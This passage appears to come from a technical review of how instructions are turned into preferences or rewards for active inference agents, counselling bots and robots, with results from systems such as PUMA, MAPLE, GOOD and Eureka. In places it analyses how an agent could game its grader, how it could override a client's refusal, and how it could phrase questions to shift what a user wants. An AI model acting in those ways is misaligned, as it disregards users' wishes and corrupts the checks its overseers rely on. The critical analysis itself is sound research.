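The formula and the prompt also specify preferences over different things. P_pref applies to the client's next message, while the prompt refers to change in the client, which is a hidden state. The distinction matters because PUMA's rules treat even tentative plans, such as "I'll try", as signs of preparation. A client might say that to end an awkward conversation, and a system that preferred such messages would count it as success even if the client did not intend to change.

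The client has no say in any of this. If a smoker told PUMA, "I don't want to talk about quitting," the system would treat the request as evidence about the smoker's stage, since its rules list refusal to engage as a sign of precontemplation. PUMA would keep the same goal and look for a better way to pursue it. That may be appropriate in a service that people join because they want to change, but it would be a serious flaw in a general assistant, because the user's instruction would never change the preferences.

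### How PUMA performed

The developers tested PUMA on simulated clients based on 38 client profiles, all starting in precontemplation. The profiles come from *CAMI*, in which Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues present a counselling agent of the same name that infers the client's state and explores topics that might motivate them. The developers compared PUMA with three versions of that agent and with two others, DIIR and CoS, using two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

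| Counsellor | Clients reaching preparation, Qwen | Average turns, Qwen | Clients reaching preparation, Llama | Average turns, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS | 7.0% | 19.8 | 3.0% | 19.7 |
| CAMI, basic | 28.0% | 16.8 | 17.0% | 18.3 |
| CAMI, text only | 31.0% | 16.8 | 52.0% | 13.9 |
| CAMI, full | 28.0% | 17.0 | 34.0% | 15.8 |
| DIIR | 52.0% | 13.1 | 59.0% | 11.9 |
| PUMA | 75.9% | 12.2 | 83.0% | 10.7 |

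The percentages fit a group of 29 clients. With Qwen, that would mean PUMA brought 22 of them to preparation and DIIR brought 15. PUMA's lead is similar with the other language model, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The way the simulator works is another possible reason for PUMA's lead. A simulated client becomes readier to change when the counsellor's words closely match a sentence about beliefs, motivations or acceptable plans in the client's profile. Each repeated match with the same sentence has less effect, so a counsellor does better by addressing different ones. PUMA's action prompt includes an instruction to avoid repetition and try different approaches, which does not come from expected free energy. In one example, a parent was worried about the side effects of a child's asthma inhaler. Two rival counsellors repeated similar questions for 20 turns and touched on only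 three of the six relevant points. PUMA varied its approach and reached preparation in eight turns.

Removing parts of PUMA reduced its performance. With Qwen, 22 of the 29 simulated clients reached preparation under the full system, compared with 18 (62.1 per cent) without action selection based on expected free energy. Removing the estimate of the client's state alone, or the world model's input to planning alone, gave the same result as removing action selection. No test changed only the preference, for example by asking the model to respect the client's wishes instead of moving the client towards change, so these results don't isolate the preference's effect.

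PUMA also averaged 4.37 out of 5 for counselling quality with Qwen, compared with 3.85 for human counsellors' replies. However, a language model gave the scores and may have favoured fluent replies that follow the textbook. The developers warn against treating results from simulated clients as direct evidence of clinical effectiveness.

On 133 transcripts of real counselling sessions, PUMA identified the client's current attitude to change 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for a larger language model given the conversation without PUMA's method. For the client's next attitude, the figures were 53.2 and 43.0 per cent. These results support PUMA's model of how clients behave, but the evaluation didn't test whether PUMA pursues the right goal.

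### Fixed preferences over a language model's marks

An earlier system kept its preferences as numbers and used a language model only to supply observations. Prakki (2024), in *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems*, built an active inference agent that chooses prompts and web searches for a research assistant. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores the assistant's answers for accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness, and scores the search results on three similar scales. Prakki set the preferences over those scores himself, with −16 for low quality and values that rise more steeply at higher scores.

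His preferences also include an example of the opacity that Wen complains about. The vector for information cannot affect which policy the agent chooses, although it looks like the most powerful preference in the model. It assigns −32 to no information, 8 to basic information and 64 to detailed information, which gives basic information a preferred probability of about 5 × 10^−25 after a softmax. But in the agent's transition model, the information state changes in the same way whatever the agent does, so the vector adds the same amount to every policy's score.

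The preferences over quality apply to GPT-4o-mini's marks, not to quality itself. If GPT-4o-mini gives high marks for accuracy to confident but wrong answers, the agent will learn to choose the prompts that produce such answers.

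## A robot arm that plans toward a learned sentence

Wen's agent and PUMA both depend on a language model already trained on English. A robot arm at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) started with no language, and its neural network learned a few words together with the sights and movements they describe. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) then used a sentence such as "put green on blue" as the preferred observation. The network searched for a movement whose predicted description matched the sentence. The work came from Jun Tani's group, and OIST's *Annual Report FY2025 Tani Unit* (2026) lists the version published in *Science Robotics* in 2025.

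### How the network learned its words

The arm handled 5-centimetre blocks in five colours. It could grasp a block, move it left, right, forwards or backwards, or put it on a green, blue or yellow one. These eight actions and five colours make 40 combinations. An ordinary control program performed each combination ten times, with the blocks in different places, while the researchers recorded the arm's joint angles and the view from a fixed camera. They paired each recording with the sentence for its action and colour.

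The model has separate networks for predicting camera images, joint angles and words. An associative network coordinates the images and joint angles and is their only link to the words. The word network has a code of ten numbers, called a parametric bias, which determines the sentence it produces. At every time step the associative network also produces ten numbers, and training pushes them towards the code. The code for "grasp red" therefore has to produce the right words and fit every recording of the arm grasping a red block.

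### The three terms of the goal loss

To plan, the researchers fix everything the model has learned and supply a goal sentence. The program adjusts the sentence code and the associative network's hidden variables, generates the images and joint angles that follow from them, and calculates a goal loss. It does this for 50 rounds and keeps the plan with the lowest loss:

goal loss = Σ (goal word − predicted word)² + k Σ (behaviour code − sentence code)² + w Σ KL[ q(z) ‖ p(z) ]

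The first sum runs over the words of the sentence and the other two over the time steps of the plan.

The first term, the language reconstruction error, is the squared error between the goal sentence and the sentence that the current code produces. Each word is encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1, so a completely wrong word adds 2 to the error. The squared error can be read as a negative log-preference, up to a constant, so one such word makes a sentence about 7.4 (e²) times less preferred, whichever word it is. "Put green on yellow" and "put red on blue" are therefore equally bad substitutes for "put green on blue", even if the person cares much more about which block moves than about where it ends up.

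The binding loss measures how far the behaviour's code departs from the sentence's code. It is necessary for planning because the predicted words depend only on the sentence code. Without this term, the planner could find a code that produced "put green on blue" while the arm did something else. The training objective multiplies this loss by a factor k of 100.

The third term is the divergence between the plan's hidden variables, q(z), and the values the trained network predicts for them, p(z). It penalises plans that stray from familiar movements, and the researchers set its weight, w, at 0.05 in training. Matsumoto and Tani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, found that an earlier planner of this kind worked best with an intermediate weight.

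This goal loss differs from the usual expected free energy in two ways, both of which also apply to the planner in *Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference* (Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues, 2022). First, the program gradually adjusts one plan until the loss stops falling, instead of scoring a list of policies. Second, the loss has no term rewarding information gain, so nothing offsets the planner's tendency to avoid unfamiliar movements.

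This tendency to stay close to the training recordings matters when an instruction leaves something out. The household robot with a flat preference for the vase was indifferent to breaking it. A planner that stays close to its recordings would copy whatever care the demonstrator took, even if nobody mentioned the vase. In one of Matsumoto and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent steered around an obstacle it couldn't sense because its training paths went around it. This protection depends on how well the recordings match the present scene. If someone had moved the obstacle, the agent couldn't have detected the change.

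### Why the goal applies at every step

Matsumoto and Tani's 2020 planner compared the goal with the predicted outcome only at the end of the plan. The 2022 version, by Matsumoto and colleagues, compared the two at every step, because some goals are activities without a final state. Their example is getting up early to run, where the aim is to run rather than to reach a destination. Their simulated agent could circle an obstacle indefinitely, and their humanoid robot could repeatedly lift and lower an object. For goals with an end, a separate output estimated the step at which the agent should stop.

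The arm's planner uses the same method with a sentence as the goal. "Put green on blue" describes the whole movement, so the behaviour code should match it while the gripper is still reaching for the green block. The early steps therefore count towards the goal, whereas under Torresan and colleagues' unshaped goals they counted as misses.

### New positions and new combinations

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues tested the planner on familiar sentences with the blocks in new positions, and on word combinations left out of training. For example, the network might have learned "move red left" and "grasp green" but never "move green left". They repeated the test with smaller vocabularies and smaller shares of the combinations in training. The table shows the average error, which measures how far the planned images and joint angles were from a recording of the correct movement.

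| Colours × verb phrases | New positions, 80% trained | New combinations, 80% trained | New combinations, 60% trained | New combinations, 40% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 8 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 5 × 6 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| 5 × 3 | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.123 |

The shares for the smallest vocabulary are approximate, since the researchers trained it on seven, six or three of its nine combinations.

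The network handled new positions well with every vocabulary. It handled new combinations nearly as well with the largest vocabulary and the fullest training, but the error almost doubled with the smallest vocabulary. With a large vocabulary, the sentence codes for the eight verb phrases formed a similar pattern for every colour, with stacking on one side, moving on the other and grasping in between. This may have helped the network because an untrained combination could fit into that pattern. With the smaller vocabularies, the patterns differed from colour to colour, which may have given the network less to extrapolate from.

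The researchers conclude that more varied training improves generalization. But the networks with larger vocabularies also had more training, from seven combinations for the smallest to 32 for the largest. Two networks each learned 24 combinations, one out of 40 and the other out of 30, and had almost the same error on new combinations (0.050 and 0.049). The larger vocabulary did not make the network more accurate, but the same amount of training covered 16 new combinations instead of six. Training on a still smaller share of the combinations did increase the error, which was 0.062 when the network learned 12 out of 15 and 0.089 when it learned 12 out of 30.

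It is therefore uncertain how much training a useful vocabulary would need. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues expect that, once there are many verbs and nouns, the number of examples needed will grow with the number of verbs plus nouns, not with the number of verb-noun combinations. For 100 verbs and 100 nouns, that would mean some multiple of 200 examples instead of a fraction of the 10,000 combinations. Their own vocabularies are too small to test this.

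The error figures also don't measure how often the arm would have done the right thing. The planner produced imagined images and joint angles, but the physical arm never carried out the plans. The researchers warn that a one-pixel error in the small camera image could put the gripper several centimetres off, enough to miss a 5-centimetre block. Each plan also took several minutes to compute.

### Mistakes that look like competent movements

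When the planner failed on a new combination, it usually produced a smooth, plausible movement with a block of the wrong colour, or the wrong movement with the right block. OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand* shows one such failure, for "put blue on yellow". The researchers acknowledge that these plans add little to the average error because they resemble the correct recording in most respects.

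A user would have trouble catching such a mistake before the arm moved. The goal loss compares words with words and codes with codes, but it doesn't compare the movement with what the sentence means to a person. If training linked the code for "put blue on yellow" to the wrong movement, the planner can satisfy all three terms and still move the wrong block. The researchers could detect the failure only because they had a recording of the right movement.

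The same model can also work in reverse, producing a sentence for a movement it observes. The robot could use this to check a plan by naming it before carrying it out. With the largest vocabulary and fullest training, the model correctly named 72.5 per cent of movements for familiar combinations and 71 per cent for new ones. When it was trained on only three of nine combinations, the rates were 70 and 41 per cent. These rates may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers describe keeping the solutions that predicted the sentence accurately, and a robot at work could not identify those. Naming also uses the same learned links as planning, so a wrong link could produce the wrong movement and still give the requested sentence as its name.

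### Where the numbers went

In this method, the goal has the same form as the training sentences, so it needs no separate translator, schema or conversion from probabilities to log-preferences. Nobody has to decide whether "quiet" means 0.6 or 0.9, and the method avoids errors such as reversed signs and vectors with an extra entry.

The recordings now determine the choices that a translator would have made. "Left" means as far left as the control program moved the block. For the household robot to follow "Tidy the room quietly", someone would have to record quiet and noisy tidying and label each one. How much mess the robot would leave to stay quiet would then depend on how the demonstrators had behaved, and no vector would show this trade-off. A designer who found the robot too noisy could not fix it by raising one number and would probably have to make new recordings.

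The vocabulary is also closed. The word network can handle at most 20 words and sentences of up to five words, counting the full stop. Its vocabulary includes "red" but not "scarlet", and "be quiet if the baby is asleep" is too long.

A pretrained sentence encoder, which turns any English sentence into a list of numbers, can remove the limit on words. *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) uses one in a small robot controller that also works by reducing prediction errors. The controller succeeded in 86.9 per cent of trials on three sets of short tasks from LIBERO, a standard robot-manipulation benchmark, and in 75.4 per cent with a set of longer tasks included. But it takes the instruction as an input, not as a preferred observation. While the robot is acting, the controller reduces errors in its predictions of images and joint positions, and no term measures whether the behaviour fits the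 sentence. The controller therefore still has to learn from demonstrations how to act on a word such as "scarlet", even though the encoder can represent it.

### A follow-up that brought back the reward

Tani's group has since tried a larger vocabulary on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) combined six verbs, six colours and five shapes into 180 commands, such as "push red cone left", and trained the robot on 60 of them by trial and error instead of from recordings. After 60,000 rounds of training, ten robots succeeded at the 120 untrained commands 85.1 per cent of the time on average. With a vocabulary of 48 commands, also one-third trained, they succeeded 29 per cent of the time. The comparison again doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity,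 since the larger vocabulary provided 60 training commands and the smaller one 16.

Tinker and colleagues say that the earlier arm's success on untrained goals rose from 57 to 71 per cent with a larger vocabulary. The closest figures in the 2024 preprint are 59 and 71 per cent, but they measure how often the model named a movement correctly, not how often it planned one.

In the follow-up, the robot hears the command at every step, but the command is no longer its preferred observation. Instead, a program rewards the robot when it has obeyed. The robot also earns a reward for curiosity, which is a form of information gain. Without the curiosity reward, success on untrained commands was only 41 per cent after the same amount of training, although it reached 80.8 per cent after twice as much. The researchers had to define every verb in numbers so that the program could judge whether the robot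 had obeyed. "Watch" means facing the object from 6 to 10 metres away for six steps in a row, and "be near" means facing it from less than 6 metres, without touching it, for five. So the programmer translates each verb once, and the robot learns to apply the definitions to new combinations.

The researchers also tested commands that broke the general pattern. They swapped the meanings of "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole", so that the robot was rewarded for doing one when told to do the other. Nine of the ten robots at first improved on the swapped commands, then got worse as they learned the general meanings of the words, and later recovered. By the end, they obeyed the swapped commands 51 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 5 to 90 per cent across robots, compared with 74 per cent for ordinary untrained commands. A family that uses "tidy the study" to mean "leave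 the papers where they are" would need its robot to learn a similar exception, and a test partway through training could show success shortly before the robot's performance declined.

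## Keeping several readings of an instruction

"Tidy the study" is ambiguous to a robot that has just joined a family who use it to mean "leave the papers where they are." The speaker might want the papers filed or left on the desk, and the sentence fits both readings. In the room with the vase, "tidy the room quietly" is instead underspecified, because it contains no words about the vase for a translator to interpret.

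A translator can handle an ambiguous instruction by listing its possible readings and weighting each one. When an instruction leaves out a detail, the translator has to notice the omission and then fill it in from another source, such as the person's habits. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) tests agents on commands like "Bring me that soda", where several drinks fit the words but the user has a fixed order of preference among brands.

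Intent Engine rejects ambiguous requests, and a translator that writes a single preference vector has to choose one reading. Two methods outside active inference instead keep a distribution over goals and revise it as they learn more.

### Weights proposed by a language model

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combine a language model's interpretation of an instruction with the person's choices between examples. One of their test tasks is planning a car journey, and the method works like this:

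1. A language model reads the instruction and proposes a weight for each concept on a fixed list, such as safety, scenery or speed. A route's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by how well the route satisfies the concept.
2. The program collects several proposals, with enough randomness to make them differ. It treats a set of weights as more probable the closer it is, on average, to the proposals. The probability is proportional to exp(−β × average distance), where β sets how quickly it falls off.
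3. The program shows the person two routes, ideally a pair that the plausible weights disagree about.
4. The person picks one and can also explain the choice or say that the pair is too hard to judge.
5. The program updates the distribution with Bayes' rule. It assumes that the odds of picking one route over another grow exponentially with the difference in their scores, so weights that predicted the person's choice become more probable.
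6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has used up its allowance of questions.

The researchers tested MAPLE with simulated people on two tasks: choosing routes from OpenStreetMap, with ten concepts, and controlling a simulated household robot, with five things to avoid, such as bumping into furniture or leaving plates on the floor. The baseline was B-REX, a Bayesian method that learns from comparisons alone. The table shows the results after five comparisons, with instructions in conversational English. "Correct rankings" is how often the learned weights predicted which of two unseen examples the person would prefer. "Extra cost" is how much worse the agent did, judged by the person's true preferences, than an agent that knew those preferences.

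| Method | Correct rankings, routes | Extra cost, routes | Correct rankings, household | Extra cost, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-REX | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
| MAPLE, Mistral-7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| MAPLE, Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.27 | 85% | 0.55 |
| MAPLE, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 0.26 | 87% | 1.00 |
| MAPLE, GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| MAPLE, GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |

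MAPLE usually did much better than B-REX, but the comparison favours MAPLE. In the household task, the simulated person named the concept that had mattered most in each choice, which B-REX cannot use. The researchers also generated the instructions from the true weights, so the instructions touched on most of what the person cared about, which real instructions often don't.

GPT-4o-mini's household result shows a risk of relying on a distribution of proposed weights. The model ranked examples about as well as B-REX, but its cost was almost three times as high because it proposed badly wrong weights for some instructions. The spread of a model's proposals measures how much its answers vary, not how likely they are to be wrong. If every proposal contains the same mistake, the distribution is narrow and centered on the wrong weights, and five comparisons may not be enough to correct it.

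Mahmud and colleagues also found that language mostly determined the relative importance of the concepts. Further comparisons hardly changed the direction of the weight vector, and the researchers suggest that these comparisons mainly calibrated its size. An active inference agent needs both the direction and the size, because it also weighs the goal against information gain.

### Goals weighed by role-play

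MAPLE can only weigh concepts already on its list. GOOD, the method introduced in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), keeps a list of goals written as sentences, and the list can grow during a conversation.

1. The list starts with a single entry, "Unspecified", which stands for a person with no stated goal.
2. The agent asks a question and the user replies.
3. For each goal on the list, a language model plays a person who has that goal, and the program calculates how probable the user's actual reply would be. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The program turns these figures into a probability for each goal.
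4. If "Unspecified" comes out on top, none of the listed goals explains the reply well, so a language model proposes new ones.
5. The program removes goals that a language model judges irrelevant or unsafe, and goals that have come last for several rounds.
6. It recalculates the probabilities and passes the most likely goals to a planner, which acts on them. If "Unspecified" is still on top, the agent does nothing that round.
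7. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the conversation reaches 20 rounds.

Step 3 relies on a language model to predict how people talk. *Language and Experience* (2025), which interprets advice in a similar way, concedes that a language model is not an accurate model of human speakers. It argues that only the relative likelihoods matter, because an error that affects every hypothesis equally cancels out. Errors that favour one goal over another still matter. For example, if the model predicts that people who want silence will demand it, the agent will mistake a polite hint for indifference. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to behaviour by having a language model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal. The robot then compares these predictions with what the person did.

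Ma and colleagues first tested the role-play step alone. They took multiple-choice questions with five options, wrote four rephrasings of each option and used these 20 sentences as the goals. Given the wording of the correct option, the method ranked one of that option's rephrasings first 94.4 per cent of the time, or 93.2 per cent when the list included "Unspecified". This test is fairly easy, since it mostly requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

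They then tested the whole system on grocery shopping, with ten simulated customers, and on a simulated household robot, with five simulated users. One baseline kept a list of goals but used a language model to pick the most likely one instead of calculating probabilities. GOOD clearly beat it on both tasks. The other baseline had no list and planned directly from the conversation. A language model acting as judge rated GOOD's shopping baskets higher than that baseline's, but human raters saw no significant difference. On the robot task, neither the language model nor the human raters found a significant difference. So calculating probabilities helps an agent that keeps a list of goals, but the experiments don't show that an agent needs a list.

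An outside test was less kind. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran GOOD and their own method, BALI, through 967 simulated cooking sessions. The robot had to help someone make a dish after hearing only vague preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast". These are the results with a small language model:

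| Method | Share of steps with the right dish ranked first | Mistakes per session |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 56.4% | 13.1 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI, without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI, with questions | 75.2% | 4.1 |

When it asked no questions, BALI was hardly better than GOOD at naming the dish, but it made about a third as many mistakes. One likely reason is that BALI scores each action by a weighted sum over all the candidate dishes, so it tends to choose actions that suit several of them, such as fetching a bowl when the person could be making porridge or a parfait. Ghose and colleagues set up GOOD to act only on its most probable goal. BALI also watches what the person does and plans ahead, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these advantages.

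*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes another version of GOOD, in which a language model compares candidate readings two at a time and the program estimates how often each one wins. On 30 multiple-choice questions, this method was right every time when the correct answer was among the candidates. Asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate or for a distribution was right 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When a language model had to write the candidates itself, the new method's accuracy fell to 33 per cent, about the same as the alternatives. Generating the candidates is therefore the harder problem, since a translator can't give any weight to a reading that isn't among them.

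Win rates also don't sum to one, since two candidates can each beat most of the others. A translator would have to convert them to probabilities before using them as weights.

### What people leave unsaid

A list of readings is most likely to be incomplete on points the instruction leaves out. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues) measured how well 2026 models handle such omissions. Its benchmark covers 290 household preferences, such as keeping fruit in the fridge or washing up before cooking. In each test, the agent sees three recordings of a user's past behavior, then gets a short instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", in a different simulated home. It has to work out which of the user's habits applies.

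The language models carried out the literal instruction over 95 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.5 received the recordings as text, it also named the relevant preference in 85 per cent of cases. Without them, the figure fell to 50 per cent. The model could still guess 82 per cent of preferences about where things go or how to handle them, but only 19 per cent of preferences about the order of tasks.

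Common sense can therefore supply some of what an instruction leaves out, though the 82 per cent score probably overstates how much. A model that knows nothing about the user can score that well only if most users in the benchmark want something fairly conventional. Common sense would be less help with a family that has unusual habits, such as keeping its bread in the oven.

The benchmark also separates finding a preference from acting on it. Xu and colleagues counted how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to correct each plan. On the placement tasks, where a correct plan has about 16 steps, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 corrections when it planned straight from the recordings, 2.4 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 0.1 when the researchers supplied the true preference. On tasks that depended on order, the plans needed 9.8 corrections even with the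 true preference, so planning was a problem there too.

This method records only the most probable preference. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2025) point out in *APRICOT* that several preferences can often explain the same behaviour. Someone who puts the milk on the top shelf of the fridge might want all dairy products there, or all tall cartons. Their robot keeps several candidate preferences and asks the user to help narrow them down.

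Some robots have no step at which they could consider alternative readings of an instruction. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gave underspecified instructions to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a sentence directly into movements. When told to "Put the apple away", the arm at first moved at random without aiming for the apple. This failure is easier to notice than an agent confidently putting the apple in the wrong place, because that agent appears to have understood the instruction.

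### Two ways to combine readings

An active inference agent normally takes one preference distribution, so a translator that keeps several readings of an instruction has to combine them into one distribution or change the agent to accept more than one. How it combines them can determine what the agent does.

The household robot from earlier switches from the vacuum cleaner to tidying by hand once quiet has a preferred probability above 0.665. Suppose the translator thinks there is a 0.3 chance that "quietly" means the person needs near-silence, so quiet should have a preferred probability of 0.99. Otherwise the word was only a figure of speech and the person is indifferent, so quiet should have a preferred probability of 0.5. This example ignores information gain.

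One option is to mix the probabilities:

0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.647

This is just below the break-even value, so the robot leans towards the vacuum cleaner and uses it with probability 0.52.

The other option is to average the log-preferences. The gap in log-preference between quiet and loud is ln 99, or 4.60, in the strict reading and zero in the lenient one. The weighted average is 1.38, which gives quiet a preferred probability of about 0.80. The robot now tidies by hand with probability 0.63.

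Averaging log-preferences may look like a technical trick, but it gives the same result as a more natural procedure, in which the agent scores each plan separately under every reading and then averages the scores. Write w(r) for the weight of reading r and P(o|r) for its preference distribution. The average score of a policy π is

Σ w(r) × [ −Σ Q(o|π) ln P(o|r) ] = −Σ Q(o|π) × [ Σ w(r) ln P(o|r) ]

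where the sums run over readings r and outcomes o. The bracket on the right is the averaged log-preference. Rescaling the averaged preferences so that their probabilities sum to one doesn't affect the choice. In the example, tidying by hand is better by 3.13 under the strict reading and worse by 0.55 under the lenient one. The weighted average is an advantage of 0.55, exactly what the combined vector gives. The identity still holds when the agent counts information gain about the room, since that term doesn't depend on its preferences.

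The two methods differ most when a reading is improbable but strict. If the translator mixes probabilities, a reading with a weight of 0.3 can raise the probability of quiet to 0.65 at most, even if it bans noise altogether, so the robot would still favour the vacuum cleaner. Averaging log-preferences has no such limit, because a log-preference can be arbitrarily negative. The table shows how much weight the strict reading needs before the robot favours tidying by hand.

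| Preferred probability of loud in the strict reading | Weight needed, averaging log-preferences | Weight needed, mixing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 34% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.000001 | 5% | 33% |
| 0 | Any weight above zero | 33% |

Sometimes an unlikely strict reading should determine what the agent does. Most people would not vacuum if there were a one-in-ten chance that someone in the next room was recovering from surgery. But in the averaged vector, the strength of a reading matters as much as its weight. If the translator assigns a loud outcome a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the weight the strict reading needs falls from 15 to 5 per cent, and the word "quietly" is consistent with either probability. A designer could cap the log-preference gap within any reading. With a cap of 4.60, a reading about noise with a weight below 15 per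 cent could not outweigh indifference in this example.

Mixing has a different weakness, which is that it can give a serious possibility too little weight to affect the choice. If "quietly" is ambiguous and a language model has to supply one number, it may well do something similar, giving a moderate figure such as 0.65 that matches neither of the things the person could have meant.

### Indifference and doubt

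Both methods produce a single vector, which doesn't record why its probabilities are spread out. Suppose the robot's preference about the papers in the study is 0.5 for filed and 0.5 for left on the desk. The person might not care, or they might care a great deal and the translator can't tell which outcome they want. For example, if two equally likely readings give "filed" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, mixing and log-averaging both produce 0.5. If the person doesn't care, the robot can do whatever is easier, but if they do, it has an even chance of doing the opposite of what they want.

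*Active inference* illustrates a related distinction with two kinds of agent that start with the same flat preferences over outcomes. One kind also holds a distribution over what its preferences might be and learns them from experience, while the other kind's preferences never change.

To represent doubt about a person's goal, the agent needs a separate belief over readings of the instruction. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) treats an unstated preference as a hidden state that the agent can learn about by asking. In the household robot, D would hold the starting weights of the readings, 0.3 and 0.7. A would hold the probability of each possible reply under each reading, which a language model could estimate by role-play, as in GOOD. Each reading would have its own C, and the robot would average the scores across readings, weighting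 each by its current belief in that reading.

The robot could then learn from later remarks. Suppose the person adds, "The baby's just gone down," and the language model judges this five times as likely from someone who needs near-silence. The weight of the strict reading rises from 0.3 to 0.68, and the probability of tidying by hand from 0.63 to 0.88. If the robot had kept only the averaged vector of 0.80, it would have no rule for how much the remark should change it.

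A belief over readings also gives the robot a reason to ask. Dutta and colleagues prove that asking is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce the agent's loss by more than the loss it adds. Before the remark about the baby, the robot's better plan is to tidy by hand. An answer would change that plan only if the person doesn't mind noise, which has probability 0.7. Vacuuming would then score better by 0.55 nats. If the person answers truthfully and the robot always takes the better plan, the question is worth 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.38 nats. In the study, where the two readings are equally likely and call for opposite outcomes, asking is worth 2.30 nats if the robot can reliably bring about either outcome. If the robot knows that the person doesn't care about the papers, asking is worth nothing.

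An agent that values information for its own sake would use a looser rule for when to ask. In the household example, learning which reading is right provides 0.61 nats of information, whether or not the answer affects what the robot does. If both ways of tidying were equally loud, the robot would still have an incentive to ask about noise, and the penalty for asking would be its only reason not to. Dutta and colleagues tested the approach mainly on a version of Twenty Questions in which the answer is always on the list and the replies are always accurate, whereas people who give vague instructions may also give vague answers.

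The robot's model must also treat the reading as something the robot's actions can't change. The best available plan has a penalty of 1.23 if the person needs near-silence but only 0.91 if they don't mind noise. If the robot's transition model, B, let a question change what the person wants, the robot could lower its penalty by asking, "You don't mind a bit of noise, do you?" The robot that woke the baby had the same kind of incentive. Fixing the reading in B removes the incentive, but it doesn't stop the robot's phrasing from swaying a real person. Ma and colleagues leave to future work the cases where an agent's questions change what the user prefers.

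## Language models that write reward functions

Even a translator that keeps several readings of an instruction has to assign numbers to each one. Most of the evidence on how well language models do this comes from reinforcement learning. Researchers have a model turn a task description into a reward function, train an agent on that reward, and measure how well the agent does the task. Rewards and log-preferences are closely related, so many of the results also apply to preference distributions.

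### Weights and targets for a robot

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had a language model produce something close to a preference vector. They wrote a fixed set of reward terms for two simulated robots, one with four legs and the other an arm with a dexterous hand. A typical term measures one quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, and subtracts more reward the further that quantity is from its target:

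reward = − Σ weight × penalty(measured value − target)

GPT-4 chooses the weights and targets. A target corresponds to the most preferred outcome, and its weight determines how strongly the robot prefers outcomes near it. GPT-4 first fills in a template to describe the motion in ordinary words, then writes code that sets these values. A motion controller uses a physics simulator to search for high-reward actions and replans at every control step.

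The researchers tested the system on 17 tasks, such as sitting down and turning on a tap. It solved about 90 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for a language model that could only combine ready-made movements. The written description mattered most for tasks that required some reasoning. Without it, GPT-4 often responded to "Open the drawer" by rewarding an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. That reward is a correct description of the goal, but the controller apparently didn't search far enough ahead to reach for the handle without a separate reward.

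The fixed terms also limit what GPT-4 can express. They don't allow rewards that change over time, so the reward for a request such as "Warm the flat before I get back" would leave out the deadline. A user can correct the robot in further messages, but Yu and colleagues note that some wishes, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to put into words.

### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, dropped the fixed terms and let GPT-4 write the whole reward function. Their system gives it a task description and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward, and then works like this:

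1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each one that runs.
3. A program scores each trained agent with a fitness function, a separate measure of how well it did the task, and keeps the reward that produced the best agent.
4. The program summarises how the fitness score and each part of that reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 revised rewards, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

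The researchers ran this search five times for each of 29 simulated tasks and compared the results with rewards written by experts. Eureka's rewards did at least as well on 24 of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent on a normalised scale. The experts' rewards may not have been hard to beat. In a survey that Ma, Liang and colleagues cite, 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were suboptimal.

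The fitness functions came with the tasks, so people had already defined success in code. Eureka used these functions to choose its rewards, and the researchers later used the same functions to judge them. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could find a reward that trains an agent towards a goal people had already defined numerically, but not that it could define the goal itself. For "Tidy the room quietly", the fitness function would need to specify in advance how much mess is worth accepting for less noise.

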